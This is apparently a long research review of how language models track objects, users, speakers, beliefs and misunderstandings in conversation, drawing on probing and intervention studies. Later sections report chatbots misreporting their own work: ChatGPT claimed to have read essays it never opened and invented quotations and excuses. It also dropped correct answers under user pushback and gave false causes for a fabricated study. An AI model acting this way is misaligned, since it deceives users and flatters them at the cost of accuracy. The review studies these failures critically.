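The failed probes alone would only weakly support this conclusion, since linear probes had also failed to find Othello-GPT's board at first. But Tang and colleagues also worked out how the model removes objects. When a text contains "Remove the jar from Box 2", the internal state at "jar" gains a kind of tag that makes the model less likely to name the jar later, whichever box the jar is in. The state at the box number also carried more precise information, about which object had left which box, but the model did not use it. Erasing that information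 had no effect on the answer, while erasing the tag at "jar" brought the jar back into it.

In the original test texts, no two boxes held the same kind of object, so a tag that didn't depend on the box always gave the right result. Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on three kinds of text where the box or the order of events matters. They wrote 300 examples of each and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object.

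| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Someone removes "the hat from Box 0". What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Someone removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat is a doubtful test, because a human reader might also assume that the writer had confused the boxes and meant to remove the hat from Box 3. The pill and peach examples don't have this ambiguity. When the researchers erased the tag in cases where CodeLlama had failed, the model named the missing pill 73% of the time but the missing peach only 24% of the time. Erasing the tag restores an object but doesn't indicate which event came last.

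BART and T5 could update their internal states at the description of a beaker because their encoders read the whole text at once. A GPT-style chatbot cannot revise its internal states at words it has already read, so it has to build any updated record at later words. According to Tang and colleagues, it builds only the part it needs. For a single question, this can work as well as keeping a running record, and the resulting state still causes the answer. The two approaches differ when the outcome depends on the order of events, as with CodeLlama and the peach.

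### From boxes to conversations

When the brother returns the umbrella, the umbrella puzzle has the same structure as the peach example. A model that worked like CodeLlama might well leave out the umbrella. Llama 3.1 70B almost never left out the peach, so this weakness may shrink as models improve, but the same model still left out the pill in 27% of cases.

For situations with a few objects and clearly stated changes, all three levels of evidence now support the claim that language models can represent and use facts the text never states. These representations are incomplete and sometimes wrong, but word associations alone would not explain why swapping one part of a model's internal state swaps two people's countries. The strongest evidence for a complete and accurate record comes from the board game Othello, which is less like conversation than the other cases.

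*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that models with fewer than a billion weights track entities in naturalistic stories better than people do. This makes it more plausible that large chatbots can follow an ordinary story, but the evidence is behavioural and doesn't show how they do it.

The internal evidence is hard to extend to open conversation because probes need labels. Feng and colleagues could list every country and occupation in advance, and Tang and colleagues used 100 objects. But nobody can list everything that might become relevant when two people plan a trip, and many of the facts are vague or only implied. If a user mentions that Ana "isn't keen on heights", it is unclear which statement about the bridge researchers should probe for. They can test selected facts, such as where Ana is staying, but a model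 could track those well and miss others that matter more.

Van Duijn and colleagues judge the internal evidence for models of the world to be stronger than the evidence for the other abilities they review, but only in limited domains. They found almost no such evidence for language models that act as agents, using tools or working over many steps. The largest model in the box experiments dates from 2024. Many newer models use private reasoning, which should help with tracking because, as Tang and colleagues point out, it divides a long series of changes into shorter ones. A chatbot that writes "her brother has returned the umbrella" in its reasoning can read the fact there later, so its internal states no longer have to reconstruct it from the earlier messages.

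## Do internal states track the speaker and the conversation?

Texts about boxes and beakers describe a situation the writer takes no part in. A conversation also has participants, who want things, hold beliefs that may be false, and accept or reject each other's proposals. A chatbot could track an umbrella perfectly and still confuse the user's statements with its own.

### Dialogue networks before ChatGPT

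*Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues, 2020) examined networks trained to continue conversations. The networks came in three designs. The first was a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The second was a recurrent network with attention, and the third was a transformer, the attention-based design that GPT-3 also uses. The small versions had about 14 million weights and were trained only on 14,000 conversations from a website for learners of English. The large versions had about 70 million weights and were first trained on 29,000 Wikipedia articles.

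The researchers trained probes on the internal states that each network passes to the part that writes the reply. As a baseline, they averaged ready-made vectors for the words in the conversation, which discards the order of words within a turn. The table gives accuracy for two of the large networks on all eight tasks.

| What the probe had to identify | Always guessing the most common answer | Averaged word vectors | Recurrent network with attention | Transformer |
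|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of answer a question calls for | 18.8% | 86.5% | 85.0% | 71.3% |
| Whether two turns agree, conflict or are unrelated | 34.5% | 70.3% | 65.6% | 58.5% |
| What a turn does, such as giving hotel details | 17.0% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 70.7% |
| What the user wants, over several turns | 6.5% | 70.5% | 73.6% | 57.5% |
| What the user wants, from one request | 14.3% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 88.5% |
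| Whom a pronoun refers to | 56.3% | 49.9% | 47.5% | 50.2% |
| Whether the mood is positive, negative or neutral | 37.8% | 75.1% | 70.4% | 58.8% |
| The topic of the conversation | 34.7% | 54.3% | 63.0% | 64.1% |
| Average | 27.5% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 65.0% |

The internal states carried a lot of information about the conversations, but on average no more than the unordered words did. On the pronoun task, every method did worse than always giving the more common answer. Both networks clearly beat the baseline only on topic, the one task that used conversations from the same source as the training data. Unfamiliar text may therefore explain some of the weaker results on the other tasks.

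Saleh and colleagues tested whether the networks used turn-taking by training new copies on conversations with the turns in random order. The average accuracy of the probes changed by at most two percentage points, and they concluded that the networks hardly used the structure of dialogue. This seems slightly too strong. Accuracy on mood fell in all six networks, by 2.5 to 6.8 points, and several of the other tasks involve only one turn, so the order of turns could hardly matter for them. Shuffling also made the networks worse at predicting real dialogue. For the large recurrent network with attention, the average penalty per token rose from 2.80 to 2.98.

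GPT-3 has 2,500 times as many weights as the largest of these networks, so the results are weak evidence about ChatGPT, but they provide a baseline for later work.

### Who the user is

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the internal states of an open chatbot, Llama 2 Chat 13B. They generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users with known traits. After the last message of each conversation, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the internal state at its final word. On conversations not used in training, the probes were right 98% of the time for age (in four groups), 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

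The unfinished sentence in effect prompts the network to make an estimate, so it might reveal what the network can work out when prompted rather than what it works out anyway. But a second set of probes read the internal state at the end of the user's own message and were still right 91% to 96% of the time, so the information was there when the network was about to reply.

The probes were less accurate with real people. Nineteen volunteers, most of them students or researchers, asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The accuracy of the age, gender and education estimates improved as the conversation went on, reaching 78% after six turns. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man, which matched the dashboard's incorrect estimate that he was a woman.

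Chen and colleagues then changed the estimates. For each trait they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, with the trait pushed in opposite directions, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings in 93% to 100% of cases. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first mentioned both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A volunteer who had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives got an eight-day one after making the same change.

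These representations clearly help cause the replies, but they do not always help the chatbot follow the conversation. Here, an internal model of the user made the replies less faithful to the facts and to the request, because a passenger's income does not affect whether an airline flies directly to Hawaii, and the volunteer had asked for ten days.

Conversations in which a language model plays a "low-status" user may also contain more obvious cues than real ones. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on messages that opened with an explicit cue about the user. In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Results were similar in two other open models. The drop may be smaller for the probes of Chen and colleagues, which were trained on whole conversations.

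Holmov and colleagues avoided artificial cues with a different method:

1. One copy of the network reads a real conversation. The researchers reduce its internal state to 128 numbers.
2. A second copy sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as their level of education. The researchers add the 128 numbers to its internal state.
3. An algorithm adjusts how the numbers are read out and added back in, until the second copy gives the answers that the network gives when it has seen the conversation. The weights of the network never change.

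Probes trained on these 128 numbers scored 0.67 on natural conversations. The probes are meant to read how the network represents the user, which may differ from who the user is. When the researchers shifted the numbers towards a different answer about the user, Llama's answer changed 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random shifts of the same size. The method is not very precise, though, since answers about other traits also changed 37% of the time.

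One of the traits was the user's intent, which matters more for following a conversation than age or gender does. Holmov and colleagues report that changing the intent a model infers changes whether it refuses a harmful request, even with the same wording.

### Who is speaking

The transcript labels each turn as the user's or the chatbot's, but the network still has to keep what each of them said separate. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied this in the open model Qwen3-32B, using conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing fictional characters. Each description implied a trait, such as patience or bravery. The researchers used a probe that could learn several patterns for the same trait.

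The network used one pattern for the character in the current description and another, almost unrelated pattern for the previous character. When the speakers alternate, this separates what the current speaker has just mentioned from what the other speaker mentioned. But the network had no fixed pattern for either the user or the assistant. The roles switched with every turn, much as "mine" and "yours" do in Othello-GPT.

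In further tests on lists of characters, the network used the pattern for the previous character to determine who came after whom and whether two neighbours had opposite traits. It did not use this pattern to determine whether anyone in the story was tall, although a probe could read the answer from it.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a similar division in the company's own chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had a model write dialogues in which a human and an assistant had different emotions. Claude represented the current speaker's emotion with one set of patterns and the other speaker's with another. The patterns stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with generic characters.

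Some of these states reflected what a message implied, not just the feelings it expressed. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The state for "terrified" was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, than when it was 1,000, even though the user expressed no fear in either version.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of how each speaker feels. A probe trained to find one identified a speaker's hidden emotion from 15 options with 76% accuracy. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. The network seems instead to look up a person's emotion when it becomes relevant. In a text where one friend was calm and another was not, the pattern for calm returned when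 a later "her" referred to the calm friend.

A chatbot can also speak as somebody else. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared three situations in the small open model Gemma 3 4B: answering as the usual assistant, playing a character such as a dog called Poppy, and writing a story about characters. The study broke the model's internal states into thousands of recurring patterns, called features, and kept those that reliably distinguished the situations. In a middle layer, the assistant and the role-played characters shared 44 of these features, while the assistant and the stories shared only 7. Strengthening certain features made a character break off and comment, as the assistant, on how it would play the part. The model is therefore in a rather different state when it plays a dog than when it writes about one, even if it produces first-person lines in both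 cases.

### What each person believes

Following a conversation sometimes requires keeping track of someone's mistaken belief, such as a user's belief that a ferry runs on Sundays. Psychologists test this ability with false-belief stories. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses one in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other.

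The researchers gave the open model Mistral 7B the story followed by a statement about what was in the pitcher. They trained linear probes on the model's individual attention units to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think it was true. Probes on many units could predict whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, probes on most units did no better than chance, but those on a group of units in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues describe the information about whether the statement was true as the model's own belief. It is safer to call it a record of the facts in the story, because the probes measure only that.

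Before any intervention, Mistral gave the right answer about a character's belief 95% of the time when the character had seen the change and 33% of the time when they had not. There were only two options, so it mostly chose what was really in the pitcher. The researchers then pushed its internal states along the direction for "true for the character but false in fact". Accuracy on false beliefs rose to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85%. Random pushes had almost no effect.

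A model that always gives the outdated answer would get every false-belief question right, so the share of stories where the model got both versions right is more informative. For Mistral, this share rose from 31% to 58%. For DeepSeek 7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. The intervention seems to have made DeepSeek favour the outdated answer without making it any better at telling who had seen what.

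Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a larger model, Llama 3 70B, finds such answers. In a lookback, the network attaches a label to a piece of information at an early word and carries a copy of the label to a later word. Attention then matches the two copies and fetches the information. In a story of the kind they used, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the network proceeds roughly as follows:

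1. The internal states at the names and objects carry labels for their order. Bob is the first person and Carla the second, and the bottle is the first object and the cup the second.
2. The state at each drink receives the labels of the person and the object that go with it. It also has a label for its own place in the order, so "coffee" carries "second person", "second object" and "second drink".
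3. At the end of the question, the network has copies of the labels for Carla and the cup. Attention matches them with the labels at "coffee" and brings back "second drink", but not yet the word itself.
4. Between layers 52 and 56 of the network's 80 layers, the label "second drink" leads attention back to the story again, and this time it fetches the word "coffee".

The best evidence for the third step is an intervention. The researchers ran the network on another story, in which Carla came first and filled the cup with tea, and copied the internal state at the end of the question into the original run. When they copied it from a layer after the 56th, the answer became "tea", as expected. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the copied state meant "first drink", because the first drink in the original story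 was beer.

A third lookback handles who can see whom. The network is instructed to answer "unknown" when a character is unaware of something, so if Bob cannot observe Carla, "unknown" is the right answer when asked what he believes is in the cup. The researchers replaced the internal states at the sentence about what Bob can see with states from a version in which he can observe her. The answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

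Bob has no false belief in these stories, because he doesn't know what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also works on the collection that Noor's story comes from. In her story, the state at "oat milk" would carry labels for Noor, the pitcher and the first contents, while the state at "almond milk" would carry labels for the coworker, the same pitcher and the second contents. Since Noor did not see the swap, the lookback for visibility would add nothing from the coworker's action to what she knows. A question about Noor and the pitcher would therefore match the labels at "oat milk", and the answer would be oat milk. If she had seen the swap, the lookback would bring in the coworker's action and the answer would be almond milk.

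This account is much more detailed than a probe can give, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model merely associates Noor with oat milk. However, the researchers tested each step on 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, so the experiments explain how it succeeds but don't show how often it uses this method. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Bortoletto and others in which irrelevant details of the prompt changed models' representations of other people's beliefs, although these representations were more reliable in larger models. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment that has changed such a representation during a live interaction. Noor and Bob are also characters in a story, not participants in the conversation like the user who is wrong about the ferry.

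### What the speakers have settled

Few published studies examine whether chatbots keep an internal record of common ground. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reviews work on common ground in dialogue, and the studies it lists evaluate models by what they write. One found that language models tend to presume common ground instead of building it.

The closest internal evidence comes from *Latent-IM* (2026), which studied a language model that processes speech. Older dialogue systems kept an explicit record of the state of the conversation and used it to choose their next move. A language model would have to keep any such record in its internal states. In three collections of conversations with a practical task, a small program that read these states recovered the state of the conversation better than programs that read a transcript. Part of the advantage may come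 from tone and timing, which a transcript leaves out. Tracking where a task stands is also simpler than tracking what two people each think the other has accepted.

The trip to the Golden Gate Bridge suggests a direct test. Researchers could write pairs of conversations that mention the same days, with the user accepting Tuesday in one and rejecting it in the other. They would train a probe on the chatbot's internal states to tell the two apart, then swap the relevant states and see whether the chatbot starts planning for the wrong day. In some conversations, the user should reject Tuesday even though Ana is free, or the probe might only detect her availability. The probe should also read the states at the point where the chatbot begins to plan the day, because the work on emotions and beliefs suggests that networks often retrieve a fact only when they use it. Failing to find a record at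 other points would therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

### Chatbots that outsiders cannot open

The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their models' weights private, so outside researchers can mostly use probes and interventions only on open models such as Llama and Qwen. Anthropic's researchers could study emotions in Claude because it is their own company's model. When Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of that study from outside the company, he had to use Llama 3.1 8B instead. The main findings held in Llama too, which makes it more likely that representations of emotions are common in language models, but the reproduction could not confirm what Anthropic had found in Claude.

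None of these studies examined the internal states of the 2022 ChatGPT or the 2023 Bing chatbot. Zhu and colleagues include scores for GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, but only for its answers. It was right 69% of the time about what a mistaken character believed, and 19% of the time about what that character would do next. GPT-4 scored 98% and 81% on the same questions. We can't tell from the answers alone whether GPT-3.5, when asked about actions, lost track of the belief or represented it but failed to use it. GPT-4's success also doesn't show that it uses lookbacks.

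There is some reason to expect the famous chatbots to work like the open ones, since their designs and training are similar. Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in three models from two companies, with 14 billion to 405 billion weights. But Bogdan and Lindsey found differences between models when they asked about sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", which force a network to connect two people with the same word. GPT-4o and most other models they tried did poorly, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, possibly because they connect people and facts differently. Any claim about whether Bing's chatbot kept track of what its users wanted rests on its replies and on comparisons with other models, unless Microsoft or OpenAI examines the original network or lets others do so.

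## What happens when the conversation goes wrong?

Outsiders have to judge the best-known chatbots by their replies, and replies after a misunderstanding are better evidence of understanding than those in a smooth exchange, where almost any response that fits the last message will do. Suppose a user asks for the way to the bank, and the chatbot gives directions to a branch of Barclays. The user answers, "No, I want to fish." A speaker who understood would realize that "bank" meant a riverbank and give new directions from the same starting point, while one who only reacted to the last message might recommend a fishing rod.

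Repair is how speakers notice and correct a misunderstanding. The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff observed that each turn in a conversation shows how its speaker understood the previous one, which gives the other person a chance to object. People normally carry on until something suggests a misunderstanding, so a smooth conversation can contain several that nobody has noticed.

### The violin and the bottle

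In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) tested repair in conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They typed, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." ChatGPT took "it" to mean the violin and said it was sorry, since violins are delicate. They then edited their next message several times and compared the replies.

| User's next message | ChatGPT's reply |
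|---|---|
| Mentions small pieces of glass but doesn't object to anything | Gives advice about the shattered bottle, without mentioning its earlier mistake |
| Says that the bottle broke, not the violin | Apologises and describes a violin falling on a bottle, which broke |
| Objects, says that the bottle broke and mentions the glass | Apologises and gives safety advice about the glass |
| Objects, says that "the other thing" broke and mentions the glass | Apologises and says that somebody dropped a bottle |

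ChatGPT's last reply is wrong, because the user dropped the violin. Pütz and Esposito take this failure as a sign that the better replies were right only by accident. ChatGPT reused the user's wording, so its success depended on what that wording happened to contain.

On one view, generating text and understanding it are separate competences, and chatbots have only the first. This view draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people can communicate without sharing thoughts, since each receiver makes their own sense of a message. A chatbot can therefore take part in a conversation without understanding it, relying on the intelligence of its user and of the people who wrote its training text.

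Luhmann's theory allows for a chatbot that converses without understanding, but only evidence about chatbots can show that they do this. The violin replies are weak evidence. All four identified the right broken object, and the last was wrong only about how it broke. But every message contained either the word "bottle" or a mention of glass, so ChatGPT never had to go back to the first sentence to find the other candidate. A message like "No, the other thing", without any mention of glass, would have been a better test.

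Pütz and Esposito also say that the system doesn't preserve alternative interpretations or re-evaluate old associations. This claim about the inside of the network, which they did not examine, is only partly right. The network can't revise its states at earlier words, but it can record at a later word that the bottle broke and use that record in its reply.

### A prime number under questioning

In another of their dialogues, Pütz and Esposito asked ChatGPT whether 9791 is a prime number, which it is. ChatGPT said no, because 97 × 101 = 9797. The multiplication is correct, but 9797 is a different number. When they asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT apologised and said that 9791 was prime after all. When they asked again, it apologised again and went back to its first answer, giving the same multiplication as its reason.

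Pütz and Esposito infer that the system is not convinced of any conclusion and follows the direction the user's question implies. According to a note to their article, ChatGPT later returned to the right answer and kept to it. They also report that on some topics, questioning did not produce wrong answers.

The chatbot may also have wavered because it was trained to please users. "Are you sure?" contains no information about 9791, but it suggests that the user is unhappy with the answer. Stone and Stojnić cite research by Sharma and others, who found that chatbots often abandon correct answers when users challenge them, and that human raters often prefer a reply that supports their mistake. A network could therefore represent the right answer and still give the wrong one, much as the model told to answer the opposite kept a correct record of who lived where. Or GPT-3.5 may have been guessing.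 A handful of dialogues with one old model aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Asking before answering

Speakers can also prevent misunderstandings by checking what the other person means. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people in 300 conversations where somebody offered emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation to charity. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote its own message. GPT-4 then labelled three ways of building common ground: follow-up questions, acknowledgements such as "I see", and requests for clarification. The table gives the share of messages of each kind.

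| Conversation | Follow-up: people / GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgement: people / GPT-3.5 | Clarification: people / GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

Some of this gap comes from training. The team trained an open model, Mistral 7B, on a synthetic dataset of preferences between answers, which made it less likely to use these moves where people did. Models that other researchers had trained on human preferences showed a similar decline. In the synthetic dataset, 18.4% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. A model trained on such data may learn not to ask questions even when it has detected an ambiguity.

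The number of questions a chatbot asks is a poor measure of its understanding, since ELIZA asked them constantly. Their timing matters more. After the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, its follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations rose to 42% of messages, well above the human rate, but it often asked them at different points than people did. Its requests for clarification matched people's no better than chance.

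*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations, including some with Bing's chatbot. The language models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of theirs. In the Bing conversations, 8% of users' first turns tried to fix a problem, but after one such turn the chance of another was 32%. The first failure may not have caused the second, because a difficult request can produce both.

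The same researchers collected 1,740 opening messages to test whether models ask clarifying questions when they should. One message was "I need to remove a heart", with no context. The models asked a suitable question in about 2% of the cases that called for one. That is a serious weakness when the user could mean deleting a symbol from a document or performing surgery. But the collection also includes "What causes tailbone pain?", and a list of common causes is a reasonable first answer to that.

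### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A chatbot that answers without asking has to revise its answer when more information arrives. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well 15 models do this. They split each of 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving school maths problems, into short pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

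In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the melting is mentioned last, the best answer until then for how long he needs is 60 / 20 = 3 hours. With the melting included, Jay gains only 20 − 8 = 12 an hour, so the answer becomes 5 hours.

Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models scored on average 39% lower when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's score fell from 92% to 71% in maths and from 93% to 46% in writing database queries. Splitting the task did little harm by itself, since models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance.

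The researchers ran each task ten times per model. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. So a model given the same facts often solved a problem in one conversation and failed it in another. The models can evidently combine the pieces, but not reliably.

Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to them. Repeating the information only partly helped. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when the pieces came one at a time, 77% when a last message restated them all, and 91% when the conversation began with the same list. Something in the earlier conversation was still interfering after the model had all the information.

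Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption. If a chatbot guesses and the user just adds another detail, the chatbot may take the guess as accepted. People also treat silence as acceptance, so this is a fair complaint about the test. Guessing early is also sensible for a model trained to be helpful. But Liu and colleagues go too far in saying that the information needed to recover the user's intent is missing. It is all in the transcript by the last message, and models do well when they get the same information as a list.

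### Do newer models still get lost?

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five models. When the task arrived in pieces, scores on a scale of 0 to 100 fell by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5 and 22 for the small open model Qwen3-14B.

To test whether a model's earlier replies were leading it astray, the researchers replaced each one with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, but in a check on 40 of Qwen's conversations, removing its replies raised scores by 36 points more than retrying with them in place. A model's earlier replies can therefore cause errors, though they sometimes contain useful work.

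Li and colleagues also examined Qwen3-14B's internal states while replacing one reply at a time. Replacements that improved the answer changed the states at the user's later messages slightly more than replacements that made no difference to it. Restoring the original states did not reliably undo the improvement. No single measure worked across the three kinds of task, and none identified what the model took the user to want.

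Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separated three things users do: adding a detail, revising one, and switching to a related task. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 got the final answer right when each kind of change happened twice.

| Changes during the conversation | School maths | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 80% |
| Added details | 96% | 76% |
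| Revised details | 97% | 77% |
| Switched tasks | 87.5% | 65% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% |

A revision such as "How about Brooklyn?" after a request for restaurants in New York is close to what Pütz and Esposito's user did with the bottle. GPT-5.5 handled such revisions almost every time. They are an easier form of repair, though, because the user has changed their mind and says what they want instead, so the chatbot doesn't have to work out what it misunderstood.

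At the end of each turn, Tack and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 state what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches, so some of the wrong answers after a switch probably came from misidentifying the request. But the rest of the conversation also interfered. When the researchers restated the current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries with switches rose only from 65% to 75%, still short of 80%.

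Conversations based on real patients' questions show a similar decline. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75 out of 100 on the first question to 59 on the next. This is weaker evidence that chatbots get lost in conversation, because a follow-up question may be harder than the first, whereas the other tests compare the same task in two forms.

### The essays that ChatGPT had not opened

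Amanda Guinzburg's June 2025 conversation with ChatGPT about which essays to send to an agent went wrong in a different way. Stone and Stojnić quote much of the exchange. When Guinzburg asked how it would know which essays were strongest, ChatGPT said it would read them as an editor or agent would. She sent a link to an essay, and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece".

Guinzburg grew suspicious and asked whether ChatGPT was really reading, since it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. ChatGPT insisted that it was, and said that the line about Madonna had stuck with it, as had a description of Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown". She pointed out that she had written no such lines. ChatGPT later agreed that she was right to be frustrated. It said that Substack was more restricted than the website Medium, so it had never seen the references. It also claimed that it could usually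 read articles on Medium, but it hadn't read the Medium articles either.

The text was coherent within sentences. Neighbouring turns also fitted together, because each reply answered her question or responded to her complaint. Stone and Stojnić note that even the excuses were well organised, contrasting the two websites and giving a cause for the missing references. The conversation as a whole became incoherent when ChatGPT said it had never seen the passages it had claimed to remember.

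Before that admission, ChatGPT's replies were largely consistent with one another, and in all of them it wrote as if it had read the essays. A conversation can therefore stay coherent for many turns while its main assumption is false. The two details that matched the essay, Madonna and Instagram, came from Guinzburg's question, which fits Pütz and Esposito's observation that chatbots reuse what users give them.

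Marcus suggests in *LLMs* that a model able to open links would probably have done better. But access is only part of the problem. Willison, in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, describes ChatGPT inventing a summary of an article after the news site blocked its browser. In both cases it could have replied that it didn't have the text. A record of what the parties have shared is part of common ground, and ChatGPT either lacked such a record or did not use it. The exchange with Guinzburg is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT failed to understand the request.

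In an earlier example, published by The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), ChatGPT's apology also failed as a repair because it gave the wrong cause for the error. After ChatGPT admitted to making up a study, the interviewer asked how the mistake had happened, and it apologised and said that its knowledge ended in 2021. Out-of-date knowledge might explain why it missed a recent study, but not why it invented one.

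### Would people do better?

People also let misunderstandings pass. In one set of conversations that Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues examined, a person played the assistant. These human assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the language models. Their users corrected misunderstandings in 3% of turns, compared with 18% for chatbot users. This suggests that the human assistants understood more without asking, but the tasks differed, so their users' requests may have been clearer.

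People don't always agree on when to ask, either. Shaikh and colleagues compared the moves that people and GPT-3.5 made at the same points in the emotional-support conversations, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was about 0.38 among people and about 0.05 between GPT-3.5 and people. The human figure is a fairer standard for a chatbot than perfect agreement, but GPT-3.5 was still far below it.

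The tests that split instructions across messages compare each model with itself, so they don't measure how well a person would cope. For a fair comparison, people would have to read the same messages one at a time and answer each immediately, with a user who never objects to a wrong guess. They would also need the transcript, because a chatbot receives the whole conversation again at each turn, while people mostly remember the gist. Some people would probably stick to an early guess too.

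The human equivalent in the Guinzburg exchange would be an assistant who can't open the links and whose pay depends on how pleased the client is. That person might well bluff, but a bluffer normally knows which essays they have read and, when caught, could say so without inventing a second story.

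## Can a model write well and fail questions on the same matter?

In one case, ChatGPT praised an essay that it had not opened. Researchers have tested language models the way teachers test a student they suspect of bluffing, by asking questions about what the model has written. The models often answer worse than their writing would suggest. But other experiments have found that a network's internal states can indicate a right answer that the model never writes.

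### The generative AI paradox

Most people can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, propose that language models differ from people in this respect. For a task t, let g be a score for producing responses and u a score for understanding them. Their hypothesis is:

if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

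Here ε is a reasonably large margin. The hypothesis compares the model with a person who writes equally well, and predicts that the person would understand more by a clear margin. It would mean little to say that a model generates better than it understands, because the two scores have no common scale.

The team measured understanding in two ways. In the selective test, the model must pick the right response from a list. In the interrogative test, it must answer questions about a text it has written.

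The selective test covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 13 datasets, three of them dialogues. For the dialogues, a model read a conversation and wrote the next line, and paid workers judged whether the line was acceptable. The model also had to choose the next line from several options. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at choosing, and on 7 of those, both models did.

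GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article every time when the wrong ones were about something else entirely. When the wrong summaries differed from the right one only in small details, its accuracy fell to 19%, while people's stayed high.

In the interrogative test, a model might write the conversation that leads up to a given line, then choose the best way to continue it. People answered such questions about the model's text more accurately than the model did. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that for people "understanding is a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text". West and colleagues suspect that models differ from people because training rewards understanding only where it helps a model reproduce text.

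### How fair was the comparison with people?

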